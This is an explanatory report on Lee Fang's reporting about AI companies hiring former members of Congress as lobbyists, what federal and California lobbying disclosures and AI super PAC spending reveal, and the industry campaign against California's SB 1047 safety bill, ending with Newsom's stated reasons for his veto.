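# Lee Fang's reporting on AI industry lobbying against state AI regulation

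## Who Lee Fang is and how he reports on corporate influence

Lee Fang is an American investigative journalist who writes about how companies, wealthy donors and interest groups shape public policy. He publishes in his Substack newsletter and on RealClearInvestigations, a news site. In 2025, after about fifteen years of writing about other industries' lobbyists, he began reporting on the artificial intelligence industry's lobbying in Washington.

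Fang started as an investigative blogger, working from 2009 to 2011 at ThinkProgress, a site run by the liberal Center for American Progress. He wrote largely about Charles and David Koch, the billionaire owners of Koch Industries. The Intercept's biographical page, *Lee Fang*, credits him with being the first to uncover the brothers' role in financing the tea party, the conservative protest movement of those years. He then held a fellowship at the Investigative Fund of the Nation Institute, wrote for The Nation, and in 2012 co-founded Republic Report, a blog about political corruption. The Intercept hired him in February 2015, and he left for Substack in April 2023. In his best-known late story for The Intercept, published in December 2022, he reported that Twitter had protected a network of accounts that the US military used for covert propaganda.

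Fang's stories in the archive of Type Investigations, formerly the Investigative Fund, give a fair idea of what he looks for. In 2012 he profiled the anti-tax campaigner Grover Norquist as an ordinary Washington lobbyist with an ideological reputation. In 2013 he and Josh Eidelson wrote that the Walmart Foundation's gifts often went to groups that took Walmart's side in political disputes. "Congress Incorporated", published in The Nation in February 2015, described lobbyists taking top staff jobs on Capitol Hill. His AI article ten years later covers the reverse move, from Congress to lobbying firms.

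Observers have mostly placed Fang on the left, with qualifications. Politico wrote in 2011 that his coverage of the Kochs had made him "something of a star on the left", and The New York Times has called him a liberal. In 2018 he shared the Izzy Award, a prize for independent journalism. Jonathan Chait, a liberal commentator who regards Fang as left-wing, wrote in 2020 that Fang's economic views were well to the left of the Democratic Party and his views on race and gender were near its middle. Chait wrote that this often put Fang at odds with other leftists.

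His recent outlets complicate the label. One is RealClearInvestigations (2018), which the RealClearFoundation started in response to what it considers ideologically slanted coverage in the major news media. The conservative Daily Signal's *Lee Fang* page lists him as a contributor, with one piece against billionaires who fund "woke math" and another on lobbyists mobilizing against Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s healthy-eating agenda. The second is the kind of story he has always written, except that the lobbyists are now targeting a Republican administration's policy.

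### Why AI companies want to override state laws

In the United States, Congress and the state legislatures can both regulate the same product. Where their laws conflict, federal law prevails, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law by setting a national standard and barring states from going beyond it. It can also set a minimum and let states add to it, which preempts little. In the AI debate, a moratorium is a federal ban on enforcing state AI laws for a set number of years, whether or not Congress has written its own rules.

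States became the main source of American AI law because Congress did not act. By the spring of 2025, state legislators had already introduced more than 600 AI bills that year. Fortune (2026) reported a year later that Congress was still stalled while states regulated how chatbots deal with children, how employers use AI systems, and what developers must do to prevent an AI-caused catastrophe. Some of these laws come from Republican states. The New Republic lists Texas and West Virginia among the states that passed AI laws in 2025. California adopted a transparency law the same year for developers of frontier models, the most capable and expensive models of their time.

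The companies say they object to a "patchwork" of state laws. A developer sells the same model in every state, so fifty sets of rules could require fifty compliance programs, or one built around the strictest state. President Trump took up the argument in November 2025, declaring that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). A related worry is that a few large states will end up governing everyone. The policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that California and New York would now shape national AI policy, a claim that Ben Winters and Ethan Weiland of the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group that favors state regulation, try to rebut in *Debunking The Deregulators* (2025). The Texas and West Virginia laws suggest that state AI regulation is not a purely Democratic project, but they do less to answer the compliance argument, since rules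 from more states make for more variety.

By August 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google were pushing both the White House and the Republican-led Congress to stop states from regulating their AI businesses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). Trade groups, which lobby for their member companies, were making the same case to the states. Kouri Marshall of Chamber of Progress told Bloomberg Government that lawmakers should be "inviting innovation, not driving it away". His group's members include Google, Apple, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

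The AI industry is divided over regulation, however. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, favors safety requirements for the largest developers, and money connected to it has helped groups that lobby state legislatures for tougher rules, according to PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*. Critics in the industry accuse the company of seeking rules that would handicap its competitors. Anthropic replies that its proposals cover only companies earning more than $500 million a year.

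### His article on AI lobbyists

Searches that pair Fang's name with preemption, SB 1047 (California's 2024 AI safety bill), Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI or super PACs turn up only one article of his on AI lobbying, *Members of Congress Increasingly Take Jobs as AI Lobbyists*, though his Substack archive may hold others. The copy on his own site is undated, but RealClearInvestigations' list of his work includes an item with exactly the same summary, dated August 13, 2025, which is very probably the same piece.

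Fang's main claim is that AI firms are hiring large numbers of former officials to influence policy. He opens with Kyrsten Sinema, the former senator from Arizona. In a promotional video for her new employer, the law and lobbying firm Hogan Lovells, she mentioned AI companies among the clients she looked forward to working with. He then discusses eight more former members of Congress.

| Former member | Party and state | AI or technology client | Role, according to Fang |
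|---|---|---|---|
| Sen. Laphonza Butler | Democrat, California | OpenAI | Consultant |
| Sen. Richard Burr | Republican, North Carolina | Lazarus AI | Registered lobbyist |
| Rep. Cheri Bustos | Democrat, Illinois | OpenAI | Registered lobbyist, through the firm Mercury |
| Rep. Kevin Yoder | Republican, Kansas | Microsoft and BigBear.ai | Registered lobbyist |
| Rep. William Lacy Clay | Democrat, Missouri | Windward, a maritime AI company | Registered lobbyist |
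| Rep. Chris Stewart | Republican, Utah | Polygraf AI and Virtualitics | Registered lobbyist |
| Sen. Norm Coleman | Republican, Minnesota | Computer & Communications Industry Association; earlier, OpenAI | Registered lobbyist |
| Rep. Jeff Miller | Republican, Florida | Palantir | Registered lobbyist, through Ballard Partners |

Other sources support at least two of these entries. Congress.wiki, which compiles lobbying filings, lists Bustos and Mercury Public Affairs under OpenAI. Bloomberg Government reports that Lazarus AI is a client of DLA Piper, where Burr works, and that he and others there draw on their government experience. This confirms the link between the firm and the client, but not that Burr himself registered to lobby for Lazarus AI.

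The larger numbers are harder to check. Fang writes that over 500 entities were lobbying on AI policy according to the latest filings, and the summary under his headline refers to "hundreds of new entities". He gives no earlier total, so readers can't tell how many of the 500 were new. He also writes that AI firms have hired hundreds of former government officials, but he names nine and gives no source for the rest. Both figures may well be right, but the article doesn't contain the evidence for them.

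Fang mentions state regulation once, when he lists federal rules meant to preempt state and local safety regulations among the subjects the 500 entities lobby on, along with data centers and government contracting. None of his eight entries describes work on preemption. Bustos's filing mentions only "issues related to artificial intelligence policy". Yoder's work for BigBear.ai concerns AI products for defense, national security and travel, while Coleman works on a campaign against antitrust legislation. Several of the other clients sell to the military or to security agencies, and their lobbyists may care far more about contracts than about state legislation. The article therefore supports the claim that preemption was a subject of AI lobbying in mid-2025, but it does not show which companies lobbied for it. Connecting a particular company to the fight over a particular state law requires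 another source.

Fang gives his opinion in the piece on power and jobs. He expects automation to replace workers on a large scale in fields as different as trucking and copyediting, though he says nobody yet knows how fast or how far it will go. He objects that the firms with the most to gain are "taking control of the policymaking apparatus" and will write the rules of that transition themselves. He takes no position in the article on catastrophic risk from AI, on any state's bill, or on whether Congress should preempt the states.

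### From payment to influence

Fang bases the article almost entirely on public records. He uses lobbying disclosures, which are reports that lobbyists or their employers must file with the government naming clients and subjects, along with Sinema's video. He quotes no interviews and no response from the companies or the former members, and he doesn't mention asking for one. Readers can look up the same filings, but the article has no account from anyone with inside knowledge of what the hired lobbyists did.

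Fang argues that AI companies pay former members of Congress, that these former members can get a hearing other people can't because they have contacts and know how bills move, and that the companies are therefore gaining control over what Congress writes. The records establish the first claim, and the second is plausible, since companies presumably expect something for their money. The third needs different evidence, such as a draft that a lobbyist supplied or an amendment that appeared after a meeting, and the article has none.

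*AI Lobby Expands*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that disclosure forms show that an organization tried to influence AI policy, but not in which direction. That matters when one large developer supports some of the rules that others oppose, because a count of 500 entities may include groups lobbying against each other. Fang can report which side Coleman is on only because the campaign Coleman works for argues in public.

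Federal filings also leave out much of the contest over state laws, because they do not cover election spending or lobbying in Sacramento or Austin. At the end of September 2025, Jenkins reported in *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules* (2025) that three new super PACs had started within weeks, two with money from Meta and one with money from the wider AI industry. Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Jenkins wrote that spending through the 2026 elections could pass $100 million, much of it on state races and state policy fights.

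Fang had run into trouble with this kind of inference before. In October 2010, a few weeks before the midterm elections, he reported in ThinkProgress that the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's best-known business lobby, paid for political attack ads out of a general fund for which it also solicited foreign money. He concluded that the Chamber was "likely skirting" the law that keeps foreign corporations out of American elections. This reasoning depends on money in a common account being interchangeable. If foreign dues go in and advertising money comes out, the dues help pay for the ads, or at least free up other money that does.

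The Huffington Post quickly repeated the story, the progressive group MoveOn.org asked the Department of Justice for a criminal investigation, and the Democratic Party turned it into a campaign message that foreign corporations were "stealing our democracy" through secret, illegal contributions. FactCheck.org named Fang's article as the origin of the allegation and called the party's version "a claim with little basis in fact". Eric Lichtblau of The New York Times criticized the article itself on a narrower point, that Fang had provided no evidence that the money from overseas had gone into US campaigns.

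FactCheck.org was judging a party slogan that had dropped Fang's "likely" and turned a suspicion into an accusation of crime, whereas Lichtblau identified a gap in Fang's own reporting. Fang had neither traced a foreign payment to an ad nor shown that the Chamber failed to keep foreign money apart from its political spending. In his defense, a trade association need not publish what each member pays it, so an outside reporter could hardly trace the money. But that is a reason to report the question as open, and the headline made it seem settled by calling the Chamber "Foreign-Funded" and saying it was running partisan attack ads.

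Fang returned to the subject in November 2012, when he wrote that the American Petroleum Institute, the largest US oil lobby, had financed attack ads while its leaders included a Saudi national, Tofiq Al-Gabsani. He based the argument on who helps run the organization, which is easier to document than how money moves through its accounts.

The AI article is better supported than the Chamber story in one respect. In 2010 Fang had to infer where the money went, but the AI article draws on lobbying registrations, which name both the client and the person it hired. He offers his own judgment of what those people have obtained for their clients, much as he did about the Chamber.

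## What lobbying disclosures show about AI companies

Fang measured the AI lobby mainly by counting clients and former officials, while other reporters and watchdog groups have added up the dollars in the same federal filings. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Neither figure isolates spending on AI regulation, let alone on state AI laws, because federal law doesn't require companies to break down their spending by issue.

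### What a federal report contains

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a lobbying firm files a quarterly report for each client. A company that employs its own lobbyists also files one, and its reported total includes what it paid outside firms. Both are due twenty days after the quarter ends, so the figures for July through September came out around October 20.

The filer gives its name, the client's name, and one dollar amount for the quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000. A lobbying firm reports its income from the client, and a company reports its expenses. The filer then chooses from a list of general subjects, such as copyright, defense or taxation. Under each subject, it describes the specific issues, gives the numbers of any bills, and names the lobbyists who worked on the subject and the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted.

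The filer does not have to divide its lobbying spending among the subjects it lists, identify the officials its lobbyists met, or state whether it wanted a bill to pass. The law defines a lobbyist as someone who makes more than one lobbying contact for a client and spends at least 20% of their working time for that client on lobbying, so a chief executive who calls a senator twice a year will not normally appear. The law's definition of lobbying also excludes advertising, polling and most other campaigning aimed at the public.

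However, companies may calculate their totals under a wider definition in the tax code, which includes lobbying state legislatures and urging the public to contact legislators. They tick a box to show which method they used. Two companies' totals can therefore cover different activities, and a total that includes state lobbying does not show how much was spent on it.

### One report on Microsoft

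*Feeling the Elephant*, by the Substack writer cainhillier, discusses a report on Microsoft's lobbying in the last quarter of 2024. Microsoft paid $60,000 to West Front Strategies, a Washington lobbying firm now called S3 Group, and the firm disclosed three lobbyists. In a chart of AI lobbying by subject, cainhillier placed the report under safety and risk.

The disclosure shows that Microsoft was a paying client that quarter, that these three people lobbied for it, and that AI was among their subjects. The $60,000 fee covers all the firm's work for Microsoft, so it can't be counted as spending on AI safety alone. The lobbyists might have raised AI at two meetings and spent the rest of the quarter on something else.

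The total that Microsoft reports for itself should also include this $60,000, so adding the two reports would count it twice. Microsoft spent $9.36 million on federal lobbying in 2025, or about $2.3 million a quarter, and a fee of this size would be less than 3% of the quarterly average.

Sorting many such reports by subject can also hide some of the issues they cover. As cainhillier points out, readers of the chart will wonder where state preemption and child safety are. They are missing partly because of "issue bundling", where filers put several subjects into one report. Assigning the whole report to one category leaves out the others, so preemption can be missing from a chart even when lobbyists worked on it.

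### Company totals

Meta spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying in 2025, Amazon $17.89 million, Google's parent Alphabet $13.10 million and Nvidia $4.9 million, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Meta, Alphabet, Nvidia and a16z spent more than in 2024, while Amazon and Microsoft spent slightly less.

The figures for the first half of 2026 come from two Axios articles, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and its July follow-up *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and from a Financial Times report that the Norwegian site Digi.no summarized in *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Microsoft's first-quarter amount is its half-year figure minus its second-quarter figure, and Meta's half-year amount is the sum of its two quarters.

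| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million | $13.1 million |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million | about $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | about $2.3 million | $2.69 million | about $5 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | nearly $2 million | $3.53 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million | $2.22 million |

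OpenAI nearly doubled its lobbying spending and Anthropic nearly tripled it, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years. Meta spent roughly $19 million in the first nine months of the year, slightly behind its 2025 pace. The growth is coming from the newer AI developers, which still spend much less than Meta. However, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* that Anthropic overtook Nvidia in the second quarter.

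POGO's third-quarter figure of $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia doesn't fit neatly with these. It was 23% higher than the second quarter's, which implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in that quarter. But by Stan's count OpenAI and Anthropic spent $3.17 million between them, and Nvidia spent less than Anthropic, so their total should be no more than about $5.2 million. POGO may have added outside firms' reports to the companies' own, or used amended filings. Whatever the reason, comparing its $7.5 million with the amounts in the table wouldn't give a reliable growth rate.

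The companies' disclosures also cover much more than AI regulation. In the first quarter, Microsoft listed education, taxes, digital trade and software patents, and Meta and Google both lobbied on children's online safety. OpenAI listed copyright, cybersecurity and cloud computing. Anthropic listed its dispute with the Pentagon, export controls and energy infrastructure. In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took Anthropic's models offline and set off urgent negotiations. Those two conflicts, rather than any fight over state law, could explain much of Anthropic's increase.

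Trade groups file their own reports, and their spending is easy to miscount. *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), by the political reform group Issue One, puts spending at $20 million for the first quarter of 2026 and describes its review as covering 11 companies "along with their associated trade associations". Fortune (2026) attributed the same $20 million to the companies alone. It is unclear which is right. Adding a trade group's total to its members' totals could also count some money twice, since members' dues help pay for the group's lobbying.

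### Lobbying firms' income and the number of lobbyists

Washington lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. This figure often appears beside the AI companies' own totals, but it includes income from all kinds of clients and leaves out the salaries of in-house lobbyists. Because a firm reports one fee per client, a hospital chain's whole fee could be counted even if AI was only one of six subjects listed. The $130 million also cannot be added to the AI companies' totals, because those already include what the companies pay outside firms.

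Bloomberg Government's own figures are hard to compare over time. It called the $37.2 million that firms earned in the last quarter of 2025 a record. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, then reported a Bloomberg Government count of more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier. That would put the first quarter of 2025 at about $39 million, which is above the record, so the method or the data must have changed. Oprysko also found that more than 100 newcomers hired lobbyists for the first time, which may be a better sign of how the field is widening.

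*Generative Influence*, by the consumer group Public Citizen (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), found that 3,570 federal lobbyists worked on AI issues in 2025, which Sludge (2026) gives as 26% of all federal lobbyists. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. The Chamber represents businesses of every kind, many of which buy AI products rather than develop them. A lobbyist who mentioned AI in one quarter counts the same as one who worked on nothing else all year, so the 26% figure doesn't measure AI's share of all lobbying. Fang's count of more than 500 entities similarly treats a company with one AI-related contract the same as OpenAI.

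### What California requires

California requires companies that employ lobbyists or hire lobbying firms to file quarterly reports with the Secretary of State. The reports list payments to each outside firm and to in-house lobbyists, other spending to influence legislation, and the bills the company lobbied on. California's rules also cover more public campaigning than the basic federal definition of lobbying does. A company with no lobbyist generally has to report if it spends $5,000 or more in a quarter to influence state policy, which can include urging other people to contact officials.

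The California reports are a better source than the federal ones on a state AI bill because they show that the company lobbied state government and usually give the bill's number. But they share the federal reports' main weakness, which is that a company that lobbied on forty bills does not have to divide its spending among them or state which it opposed. Reports for July through September are also not due until the end of October, by which time the governor has usually signed or vetoed the year's bills, as happened with SB 1047.

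AI and cryptocurrency companies spent over $39 million on California politics in 2025, according to Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that campaigns against large technology companies. That total combines two industries with different aims and does not measure lobbying on AI bills.

Groups that favor regulation also have to report their state lobbying. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reports that Encode AI and the Secure AI Project spent nearly $50,000 in Nebraska between January and mid-March 2026, not counting staff time, while promoting a bill that would require companies operating AI chatbots to submit safety plans. The Examiner considers this a large sum for state lobbying. It is small compared with the federal totals, but far fewer lobbyists compete for a state legislature's attention. PYMNTS reports that groups seeking tougher rules can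 now afford to lobby steadily in state capitols.

### Election money on both sides

AI companies and their executives and investors have put far more into elections than the companies have into lobbying. They had given over $180 million to super PACs and politically active nonprofits ahead of the 2026 midterms, according to *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) by Campaign Legal Center, which advocates stricter campaign finance rules. The total includes money from both Anthropic and its opponents, so it is not the amount spent against regulation.

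A super PAC active in federal races must report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) who gave it more than $200 and which candidates it spent money for or against. A nonprofit under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code can also spend on elections, but it generally doesn't have to name its donors. When such a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit as the donor, and the public may not be able to find out who funded the nonprofit. Committees active in state races report to the states, which each have their own rules.

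The largest network is Leading the Future, which a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped start in August 2025. Its leaders said they would be a "counterforce" to people trying to slow AI deployment and "erect a patchwork of regulation", Fortune (2025) reported. By February 2026 the group claimed funds of $125 million, according to Sludge, and super PACs with money from Meta planned to spend $65 million.

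Meta has focused its political spending on the states. Tech Oversight's newsletter *Big Tech Buying Influence, Threatening Nonprofits, and … Summoning the Antichrist?* names a California committee and a national one, the American Technology Excellence Project, each of which pledged tens of millions of dollars to shape state technology law. The newsletter also describes OpenAI as a funder of Leading the Future, but *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), published in The Intercept, traces much of that group's money to an OpenAI executive and investors in the company. The records list Brockman's gifts as his own, however close his interests are to OpenAI's. He and his wife also gave $25 million to President Trump's political action committee, more than ten times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026.

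On the other side, Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, half of it in late July 2026 (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). The group is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit with affiliated super PACs, though Earle's New York Post article calls it a super PAC. One of the network's leaders is Chris Stewart, the former Utah congressman whom Fang listed among the AI industry's lobbyists. In July, the group announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action was therefore wrong to tell POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", although his side has less.

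The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had written an AI regulation bill and was running for Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites Sledge's analysis that they spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. Earle puts spending by Anthropic-affiliated groups in support of Bores at $10 million. If the two counts cover the same groups, the two sides spent nearly equal amounts on the race. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June.

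Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election by October 26. Sledge also found that it had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group alleges breaks FEC disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

Campaign ads can be a poor guide to what their sponsors want. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Think Big, an affiliate of Leading the Future, praised the Utah Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA", while another ad promoted the Texas Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior".

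## The lobbying campaign against California's SB 1047

Fang's article on AI lobbyists does not discuss SB 1047, the California bill that set off the first big fight over a state AI safety law. The evidence about that fight comes from opponents' letters and from other reporters, several of whom openly wanted the bill to pass. In *Lies and deception*, the journalist Garrison Lovely and a co-author reported the kind of hire that Fang writes about: a16z hired one of Governor Gavin Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. Newsom later vetoed the bill.

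### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill by helping to write it and campaigning for it. SB 1047's sponsors were Economic Security California Action, the youth group Encode Justice, and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* lists the center as a co-author of the bill.

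The bill covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Lovely wrote in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* in August 2024 that no known model had used that much computing power. The bill also covered some fine-tuned versions of covered models, if the fine-tuning (further training) used at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

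SB 1047 would have required developers of covered models to write and follow a safety plan, protect their models against theft, hire an outside auditor and be able to shut a model down in an emergency. They would also have had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not cause a catastrophe, defined as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. These duties would have applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based.

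California's attorney general could sue a developer for breaking these rules even if nobody had been hurt. As the bill stood in early August, a first violation could cost a developer 10% of what it had spent on computing power for the model, and each later violation 30%. If the developer had spent $100 million, that would be $10 million and then $30 million. The attorney general could also seek an order to shut the model down or delete it. Developers had to certify the model's risks under penalty of perjury, so lying could be a crime.

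Wiener amended the bill in mid-August. He removed the perjury provision and the new state agency that would have overseen developers, and he changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", a lower and more familiar legal standard. The amended bill let the attorney general seek civil penalties only after actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A fine-tuned model counted as a covered model only if the fine-tuning cost at least $10 million. Opponents wrote much of their best-known material before these changes, so some of it describes provisions that were changed or removed before the bill reached the governor.

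The state Senate had passed an earlier version in May by 32 votes to 1, Fortune (2024) reported. The full legislature passed the amended bill "overwhelmingly" at the end of August, according to MPR News (2024), and Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

### How the opponents campaigned

Some of the largest AI developers wrote to lawmakers under their own names. Meta said the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", and Google said it would make the state "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). OpenAI took no public position until August, when it told Wiener that serious AI risks were a national security issue and belonged with the federal government. A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral but would prefer a national law.

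Anthropic instead offered to support the bill if Wiener dropped what it called "broad pre-harm enforcement". Under its proposal, developers would write safety plans as they saw fit and share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. Wiener told Lovely that he liked the bulk of Anthropic's proposals but was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurred. The August amendments removed most of that enforcement. This is the clearest case in the fight of a company asking for a change and getting it, and Anthropic was prepared to support the result. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account drawn from anonymous supporters of the bill, says that Anthropic eventually supported it and that Elon Musk's xAI did too.

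The most vocal opponent was a16z, which had investments in nearly 100 AI companies. In June it published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), an interview in which its partner Anjney Midha asked Californians to call their Assembly members and urge a no vote. Its founders and partners also wrote against the bill in the Financial Times and Fortune. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI scientist, wrote in Fortune that the shutdown rule would "devastate the open-source community". Lovely found that the article did not disclose a16z's investment in her company. According to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics*, the investor Ron Conway, an influential Democrat with stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, was also involved in the campaign.

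Very few dollar figures are available for the lobbying against SB 1047. Google spent $10.7 million on lobbying in California from July through September, its most ever for a quarter in the state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024). But Google was also fighting a bill that would have made technology platforms pay news outlets, so its total doesn't show what it spent on SB 1047.

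Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, organized a letter in which more than 130 founders warned that the bill's "vague language" could "kill California tech". Founders of small startups make more sympathetic opponents than Google, and a16z likewise presented itself as the defender of "little tech". But a16z was also an investor in OpenAI, and its co-founder Marc Andreessen sat on Meta's board.

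Trade groups had the widest membership of the bill's opponents. Kloczko noted in *Newsom Touts Regulating Tech While Vetoing Bills Actually Regulating It* that TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. TechNet argued that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety. Its members included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple, but also Anthropic, so a trade group's position is weak evidence of what any one member wanted.

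Several California Democrats in Congress campaigned against the bill, though members of Congress rarely do this with state legislation. Zoe Lofgren, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". She then joined Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and others in a letter to Newsom. Nancy Pelosi cited that letter and Li's article when she came out against the bill, and OpenAI cited Pelosi and the other representatives when it asked for a veto. The opposition looked broader than it was because some of these opponents were repeating one another. Lovely points out that Lofgren has taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from technology companies and venture capitalists and that her daughter works for Google's legal team. These ties don't show why she opposed the bill, since a representative from Silicon Valley might have opposed it without them.

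### The arguments over open models and startups

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the most detailed case against the bill in a letter to Wiener dated August 2, 2024, which answered his complaint that the firm was spreading fear. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, argued that a state should punish people who misuse AI rather than regulate the companies that develop it. Federal law already forbids building biological weapons and carrying out large cyberattacks, so he thought the bill would add many costs and few benefits. He also argued that it would unconstitutionally burden interstate trade, and that nobody could say what "reasonable assurance" required.

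However, existing criminal law does not fully address the concerns of the bill's supporters. It punishes the person who carries out an attack, whereas SB 1047 was meant to make the developer test the model beforehand. Someone who thinks a model could help kill thousands of people will consider later prosecution a poor substitute for testing.

The objection about open models is stronger. Companies such as Meta publish models that anyone can download and modify, and many startups and academics build on them because they can't afford to train their own. After release, the developer can't control what people do with the copies. Midha compared the bill to holding a carmaker liable for accidents in cars that drivers had modified. If Meta stopped publishing its best models to avoid the risk of liability, startups would suffer even though the bill placed no duties on them. Yann LeCun, then Meta's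 chief AI scientist, made this argument, saying that Meta would be fine but "AI start-ups will just die".

Wiener replied that the bill had never required a developer to be able to shut down modified copies outside its control, and he amended it to make this clear. The amendment addressed the shutdown rule but not the worry about liability. Before releasing a model, a developer would still have had to consider whether someone could turn it into a weapon. Supporters would say that developers should consider this. The two sides disagreed about whether open release is worth that risk, and redrafting the bill could not have settled that disagreement.

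The claim that the bill would regulate startups directly is much weaker. Ramaswamy wrote that even early-stage startups "routinely" exceed $100 million in training costs, but his evidence was that many had raised more than that from investors, not that they had spent it on training one model. He also wrote that at least three existing models, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1-405B and GPT-4, exceeded the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. The bill applied that threshold only to fine-tuning, and these were original models.

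He did find one gap in the supporters' account. They often said that the bill applied only to models costing over $100 million, but at that point its fine-tuning clause had no minimum cost. Few startups would have reached the clause's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $30 million if 10^26 operations cost about $100 million.

Midha also argued that a fixed computing threshold would soon be out of date, since computing gets cheaper and smaller models catch up with larger ones. This is a fair criticism of using computing power to measure danger. But his interviewer then said that a 1990s Macintosh would have met the bill's parameters, confusing a computer's speed with the total number of operations in a training run. An iPhone 14, which performs 15.8 trillion operations per second according to Ramaswamy's letter, would take about 200,000 years to perform 10^26 operations.

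Midha called the harms the bill addressed "largely science fiction and theoretical" and said legislators should worry about phishing and deepfakes instead. The sponsors told Lovely they were thinking of catastrophes well short of human extinction. Three AI experts and a scholar of internet law wrote in support that such risks could arise "within years, rather than decades". More than a hundred researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic also supported the bill, some of them against their employers' position.

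### Whether the campaign misdescribed the bill

Lovely and his co-author accuse a16z of lying. The text of the bill clearly contradicts the firm on one point. Midha said developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for dangerous purposes, but the bill asked for reasonable assurance and stated that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The founders' letter was also wrong to say that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". The criminal provision concerned perjury, which a developer would not have committed by honestly failing to foresee a misuse.

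Ramaswamy's letter was more careful. He accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but argued that executives would still be afraid to swear to something as uncertain as the risks of a new model. That is a reasonable objection, but the request for voters to call their representatives came in the June interview, not in his letter. According to Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, the letter to Newsom from members of Congress contained another mistake. It said that the bill would force companies to follow federal guidance that did not yet exist, but the guidance did exist and the bill did not require anyone to follow it.

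*Lies and deception* concedes that some critics, such as Timothy Lee and Dean Ball, argued against the bill in good faith. Other critics attacked it for being too weak. Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024), who run the Transparency Coalition, wrote in *California SB 1047* before the final vote that technology lobbyists had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog". Their coalition had wanted rules on training data.

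### Whether lobbying explains the veto

Newsom's main stated reason for the veto was that the bill regulated models by size. He wrote that this could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's "most basic functions", whether or not anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting. According to Fortune (2024), he pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 largest AI companies were in California and that he had just signed 17 other AI bills.

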